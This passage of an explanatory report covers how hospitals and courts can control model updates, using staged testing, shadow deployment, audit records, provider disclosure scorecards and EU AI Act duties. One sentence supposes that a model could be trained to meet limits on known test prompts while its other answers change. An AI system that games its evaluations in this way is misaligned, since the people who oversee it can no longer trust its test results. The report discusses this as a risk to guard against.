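Review also takes time that a patient may not have. Advice to call an ambulance shouldn't wait twenty minutes for a nurse to approve it. The hospital could send it immediately and hold back only the answers that tell patients to wait or stay at home, since underestimating urgency is the more dangerous error. Patients should still see emergency instructions while they wait for the nurse.

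Human reviewers make mistakes too, and seeing a model's wrong advice can make their judgment worse. A clinician could decide before looking at the model's answer, but this takes about as long as working without the tool, so it makes most sense for the riskiest cases. A hospital can also measure how much its reviewers miss by adding answers with known errors to the review queue, with a safeguard that stops those answers from reaching patients. If the reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted errors, they are probably missing about 30% of similar real errors.

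## Controlling updates and keeping records that can be audited

Reviewing answers one at a time catches some errors, but the provider still decides which version of the AI produces the answers. A hospital or court can take over part of that decision through change control, the rule that no new version enters use until someone has tested, approved and recorded it. The organisation also needs to keep records complete enough for an outsider to work out what went wrong if a bad answer still gets through.

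### How a hospital or court would run it

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a three-part framework for organisations that depend on a model they don't control. A production contract lists rules for the model's output, with a measurable limit for each (it isn't a legal contract with the provider). A regression suite is a set of test cases grouped by the kind of risk an error would create. A compatibility gate compares the results for each group with the contract, and any shortfall stops the update until someone has reviewed it. In the paper's example, a tool that writes software must pass more than 95% of its database tests, follow the required format every time and produce no security violations.

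A hospital or court service could apply this as follows:

1. Request a fixed snapshot instead of an alias, and save the system prompt, the settings and the documents that the tool searches.
2. When a new snapshot comes out, send it the same requests as the current one, but don't let anyone act on its answers.
3. Compare the two versions separately for each category of risk.
4. Approve the new version only if it meets every limit, and set the limits before seeing the results.
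5. Keep the old version ready for use.
6. Tell users what changed and when, including any kind of answer that got worse.

*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) calls the parallel running in step 2 a shadow deployment. It needn't take much staff time. If a triage tool answers 1,000 messages a week and the two versions recommend different levels of urgency for 5% of them, clinicians have to read only 50 pairs of answers. They would miss errors that both versions make, but those errors don't affect the choice between the two.

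Shadow running works less well for long conversations. The patient replies to the current version's question, but the new version's question might have been different, so the two versions are hard to compare after the first reply. Zhou also suggests limited rollouts with stopping rules set in advance, which would test whole conversations but expose some patients to the new version.

With the 300-case panel described earlier, the comparison might look like this (all the figures are invented):

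| Category | Cases | Minimum correct | Current version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | 120 | 118 | 119 | 115 |
| Ordinary requests | 60 | 48 | 49 | 57 |
| Traps | 60 | 54 | 55 | 58 |
| Rewordings | 30 | 27 | 28 | 27 |
| Later messages | 30 | 27 | 28 | 28 |
| Total | 300 | | 279 | 285 |

The new version gets six more cases right, but it misses five emergencies while the current version misses one, so the hospital blocks the update. The hospital could change the prompt and test again, wait for the next snapshot, or use the new version only for ordinary requests.

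A strict limit will sometimes block a version that is no worse than the current one. A tool that misses 1% of emergencies would score below 118 in about 12% of runs. Repeating the test only after a failure would bias the result towards approval, so the hospital should set the number of runs beforehand. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out how to set such limits, or how many runs are enough.

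Zhou recommends separating the people who develop a tool from those who check its test results. Zhou also recommends rerunning the tests after changes to the prompt or the way the tool ranks documents, and after major updates to the documents. In *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad (2026) add that changes in the hospital, such as a new blood analyser or new reference ranges, can make earlier test results invalid even if the model stays the same.

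The date of the switch also matters for a court. In the earlier fee waiver example, running both versions on last month's applications would have shown the drop in recommended waivers before it affected anyone. The court could then have rejected the update or adopted it from a published date.

Going back to an old version of the model is safe only if the organisation has kept everything that went with it, because combining the old version with the new system prompt creates a system that nobody has tested. The organisation also needs a way to work without the model, such as a phone line staffed by nurses, in case the provider withdraws the old version or both versions fail.

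#### What the exploratory test found

Chishti and colleagues tried their framework on 25 coding prompts, none of them medical or legal. The prompts covered logins, data checks and output in strict formats. They entered each prompt three to five times in the web interface for seven Claude models, ranging from Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 to Opus 4.6. They did much of the checking by hand.

Code for logins and databases stayed stable from model to model, but tasks that required JSON, a strict data format, varied more. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data. In a hospital, a similar change could prevent the record system from reading a medically correct answer.

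The researchers also found that a database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. They take this as a sign of a silent update, but chance explains it at least as well, since they also saw output from the same prompt pass in one run and fail in another.

They report no pass rates, so their results don't show how many bad updates a gate would stop. The results do suggest that testing each category separately can reveal problems that a total score hides, though the Swedish medical benchmark described earlier is stronger evidence for this.

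### The cost of staying on a fixed version

A fixed version of a model isn't trained on anything new, so its output won't reflect a new drug warning or court ruling unless retrieval supplies it. It also keeps its old errors, so delaying an update can harm patients too.

Suppose 3% of a tool's 1,000 weekly answers are unsafe, and a new version would reduce this to 2%. Each week spent testing the new version then results in ten avoidable unsafe answers. But if the new version would raise the rate to 8%, and the hospital would take three weeks to notice, testing first prevents 150 unsafe answers. If the test catches every bad update, a three-week test is worthwhile when more than one update in six is bad, and a one-week test when more than one in sixteen is. Hospitals that keep the old version until they have tested the new one therefore need to test quickly.

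Some problems are too dangerous to leave for even a week. If the model's provider discovers that the model recommends a fatal dose of a common drug, the hospital should stop the tool from answering dosing questions while hospital staff test the corrected version.

The provider will eventually retire the old version, and the date can differ by months between services. Before choosing a service, a hospital should ask how much notice it will get. A hospital that runs an open model on its own machines would avoid forced retirement, but it would have to find and install any fixes itself.

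### What a record must contain

If a patient sues in 2028 over advice that a tool gave in 2026, the hospital will need to show what the tool received, what it produced and what happened next.

| What to record | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Snapshot identifier, and any fingerprint the service returns | To identify the version and find other answers it gave |
| System prompt | To check whether standing instructions caused the error |
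| Settings, such as temperature | To repeat the request under similar conditions |
| Retrieved documents, exactly as the model received them | To see whether an outdated guideline or judgment misled it |
| Full conversation, including the output | To examine the effect of earlier messages and see the exact answer |
| Date and time | To compare the answer with the dates of known updates |
| Who relied on the answer, and what they did | To trace any harm and establish whether anyone checked the answer |

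Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad recommend that laboratories record the model version, the prompt structure and the settings, and control the versions of the documents the tool retrieves. A web link to a guideline isn't enough, because the publisher may change the page.

These records would also help a hospital limit the harm from a faulty update. If an update made its drafting tool omit penicillin allergies, the hospital could find every discharge summary that version had drafted and warn the affected patients. Without the snapshot identifier, staff would have to recheck all the summaries, including those from before the update.

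Storage isn't a serious obstacle. A conversation of 10,000 words takes up about 60 kilobytes, so 1,000 of them a week would add up to roughly 3 gigabytes a year, not counting any retrieved documents. Retired models are a harder problem. Nobody outside the provider can rerun a closed model once it is retired, so an auditor may have only the saved output to examine. The same problem arises with AI output offered in evidence.

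#### Patient confidentiality

Zhou recommends that logs mask or leave out sensitive content but contain enough information about prompts, versions and outputs to investigate an incident. This is difficult when the sensitive details affected the answer. For a pregnant patient with a headache, an auditor can usually do without her name but needs to know her age, that she is pregnant and when the headache began. If the hospital has masked those details, rerunning the request would give the model a different question.

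One solution is to keep two versions of each record. Staff could use a masked version for routine monitoring. The hospital could encrypt the full version, restrict it to investigators, log each access and delete it on a set date. This reduces the risk to patients but doesn't remove it, because any copy of a medical conversation can leak.

#### Legal privilege

Legal privilege protects confidential communications between lawyers and their clients, and US law also gives some protection to a lawyer's preparation for a case. A conversation with a model may reveal both. If a lawyer asks which of her client's arguments is weakest, the record would be useful to the other side. But if she deletes it, she may be unable to show how a false quotation got into her brief.

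If a firm stored the technical details separately from the conversation, it could disclose the snapshot, settings and time without revealing the question. If that wasn't enough, a judge could read the conversation privately and decide what the other side may see. Judges' own use of AI raises a similar problem, because courts keep their deliberations confidential. A court could seal its records and open them only to investigate a suspected error.

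### What providers disclose

Even a careful hospital depends on the provider to identify the model correctly. Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard (August 2026) measures how much providers disclose about versions and changes. It covers nine companies that offer their own models and seven hosts that run models for customers. One rater answered up to 29 questions about each of the nine companies, using public documents and ordinary developer access.

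The providers' mean score was 16.4 out of 37, or 44.4%. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8. On a separate four-point scale for hosts, Fireworks scored two and the other six scored three.

A hospital will learn more from particular answers than from the totals:

| What the provider does | Providers |
|---|---|
| Includes a version or date in its model identifiers | 9 of 9 |
| Publishes release notes or a changelog | 8 of 9 |
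| Publishes safety results as numbers | 7 of 9 |
| Documents how to request a fixed snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| Publishes a map from each alias to its current snapshot | 2 of 9 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in its release notes | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact snapshot it evaluated | 1 of 9, in part |
| Lets outsiders tie an API response to the evaluation of that version | 0 of 9 |

An API is the interface through which a customer's software sends requests to the model. The last row means that a customer can't confirm that the model answering a request is the one the provider tested for safety. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but developers request snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. The report doesn't state which snapshot produced the results.

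Anthropic came closest, stating that it evaluated the final released snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7, although some of its figures on dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal versions. But customers still have to trust the company that their requests go to this snapshot.

Replicate, one of the hosts, has a better system. It identifies each deployment by a content hash, a code that is computed from the deployment's files and changes if they do. An evaluator who notes the hash can later request the same version. The customer must still trust Replicate to run the right files, but the example shows that providers could identify versions much more precisely.

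The scorecard has some weaknesses. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not score the providers independently, so nobody knows how closely two raters would agree. The paper also gives both three and four as the number of providers that document changes in the behaviour of existing versions. The 44.4% figure was calculated by dividing every score by 37, although two providers without a comparable chatbot could get only 35 points. This makes little difference, since averaging the nine percentages gives 45.0%. Abraham and Bucknall add that a low score shows a lack of public disclosure, not misconduct.

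Testing a service independently may also conflict with its terms. Six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking directly or have rules on competing products that might discourage it. Cohere, a Canadian provider, forbids access "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes", which could cover a hospital testing its own triage tool, even though the hospital isn't building a rival model. The hospital should get written permission for its reference panel before it signs the contract. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or public oversight.

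#### When a provider should have to disclose a change

Current rules often refer to a "material" or "substantial" change without defining a clear threshold. Abraham and Bucknall suggest three triggers instead:

| Trigger | What would set it off | What the provider would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in benchmark scores or refusals, or a dangerous new ability | Repeat the full safety evaluation |
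| Drift | A measurable shift in answers to a large fixed set of prompts | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to a system prompt, classifier, retrieval system, router or similar part | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

The component trigger would be the easiest to apply, because a provider knows when it changes a system prompt and doesn't have to measure the effect first. It would have covered OpenAI's emergency change to GPT-4o's system prompt in April 2025. But a large service may make many small changes a week, and a hospital that received a notice of each one might stop reading them. Notices would be more useful if they separated changes that could affect medical or legal answers from the rest.

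The capability and drift triggers need numerical limits, and Abraham and Bucknall offer theirs only as illustrations. Providers might also train their models to stay within the limits on known test prompts while the answers to other questions change. Changing some of the prompts regularly, or giving approved outsiders secret ones, would reduce this risk. Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to object to the cost and extra scrutiny, but they point out that aviation and medicine already have formal rules for disclosing changes.

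### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act addresses updates and records more directly than the court rules described earlier, but most of the relevant duties haven't taken effect. These duties apply to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. An AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it. Annex III adds other systems, including those that triage emergency patients and those that help judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. It doesn't list research tools for lawyers.

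The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. The postponement doesn't name the articles on monitoring after release and serious incidents. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), the general starting date remained August 2026 except for provisions with their own dates, so the articles on monitoring and incidents may formally apply already. But they cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that define such systems were also postponed, so they probably have little practical effect yet.

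#### Logs and monitoring

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications and monitor how the system works. The Act specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Article 12 doesn't expressly require the logs of a medical device or a judge's research tool to include the snapshot, the system prompt or the retrieved documents, but a log that doesn't identify the version would be of little use for detecting a modification.

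Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems. Both periods are subject to data protection law. Six months may be too short for an audit, since patients in Ireland, for example, generally have two years to sue over an injury. But EU data protection law forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires, so a hospital would have to justify a longer period.

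Under Article 26, a hospital or court must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also tell people when it uses a system in Annex III to help make decisions about them, but the article doesn't explicitly require it to say which version. Providers need a plan for monitoring their systems after release. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on these plans, only three months before the duties for Annex III begin.

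#### Serious incidents

The Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other event that "directly or indirectly" leads to certain harms, including death, serious harm to health and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights (European Commission, 2025, draft guidance). Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* gives an incorrect medical analysis as an example of an indirect cause.

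Providers generally have 15 days to report a serious incident, or 10 if someone has died (European Commission, *Article 73*). A hospital or court must tell the provider immediately, which means within 24 hours under the draft guidance (Taylor Wessing, 2025).

For medical devices, however, incident reports under the Act cover only breaches of fundamental rights. If an update to a device's AI injures a patient, the maker reports the injury under medical device law instead. For a tool used by judges, the main concern would probably be fundamental rights, for instance if an update led it to treat one group of defendants more harshly. People might not notice such a pattern without records from many cases.

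Article 73 also requires a provider to inform the authorities before it alters a system during an investigation in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. Withdrawing a dangerous version quickly could therefore destroy evidence. If the provider uses fixed snapshots, it can move patients back to the old version immediately and keep the faulty one for investigators. If it instead pointed an alias to a repaired model, investigators would have nothing to test unless it had saved the faulty model's files.

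#### Substantial modification

A system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change after release that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. Providers of systems that continue to learn can describe future changes in the original assessment, much as the FDA allows in a change control plan.

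The definition doesn't include a numerical threshold, so if a new model changes 5% of a triage tool's recommendations, someone has to decide whether this affects the tool's compliance. A device maker that builds on another company's model may not know that the model has changed. The Act requires makers of high-risk systems to have a written agreement with their suppliers about the information the makers need. It would be sensible for this agreement to require notice of updates.

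Device makers may eventually have fewer duties under the Act. The Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which requirements, including those on logs, it will limit where medical device law already gives equivalent protection.

The Act will also exempt systems already on the market when its main duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. This gives makers a reason to avoid large updates or divide them into smaller ones. The exemption is temporary for systems intended for public authorities. If a maker releases a research tool for judges in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design, the maker and the courts that use it will have until 2 August 2030 to comply.
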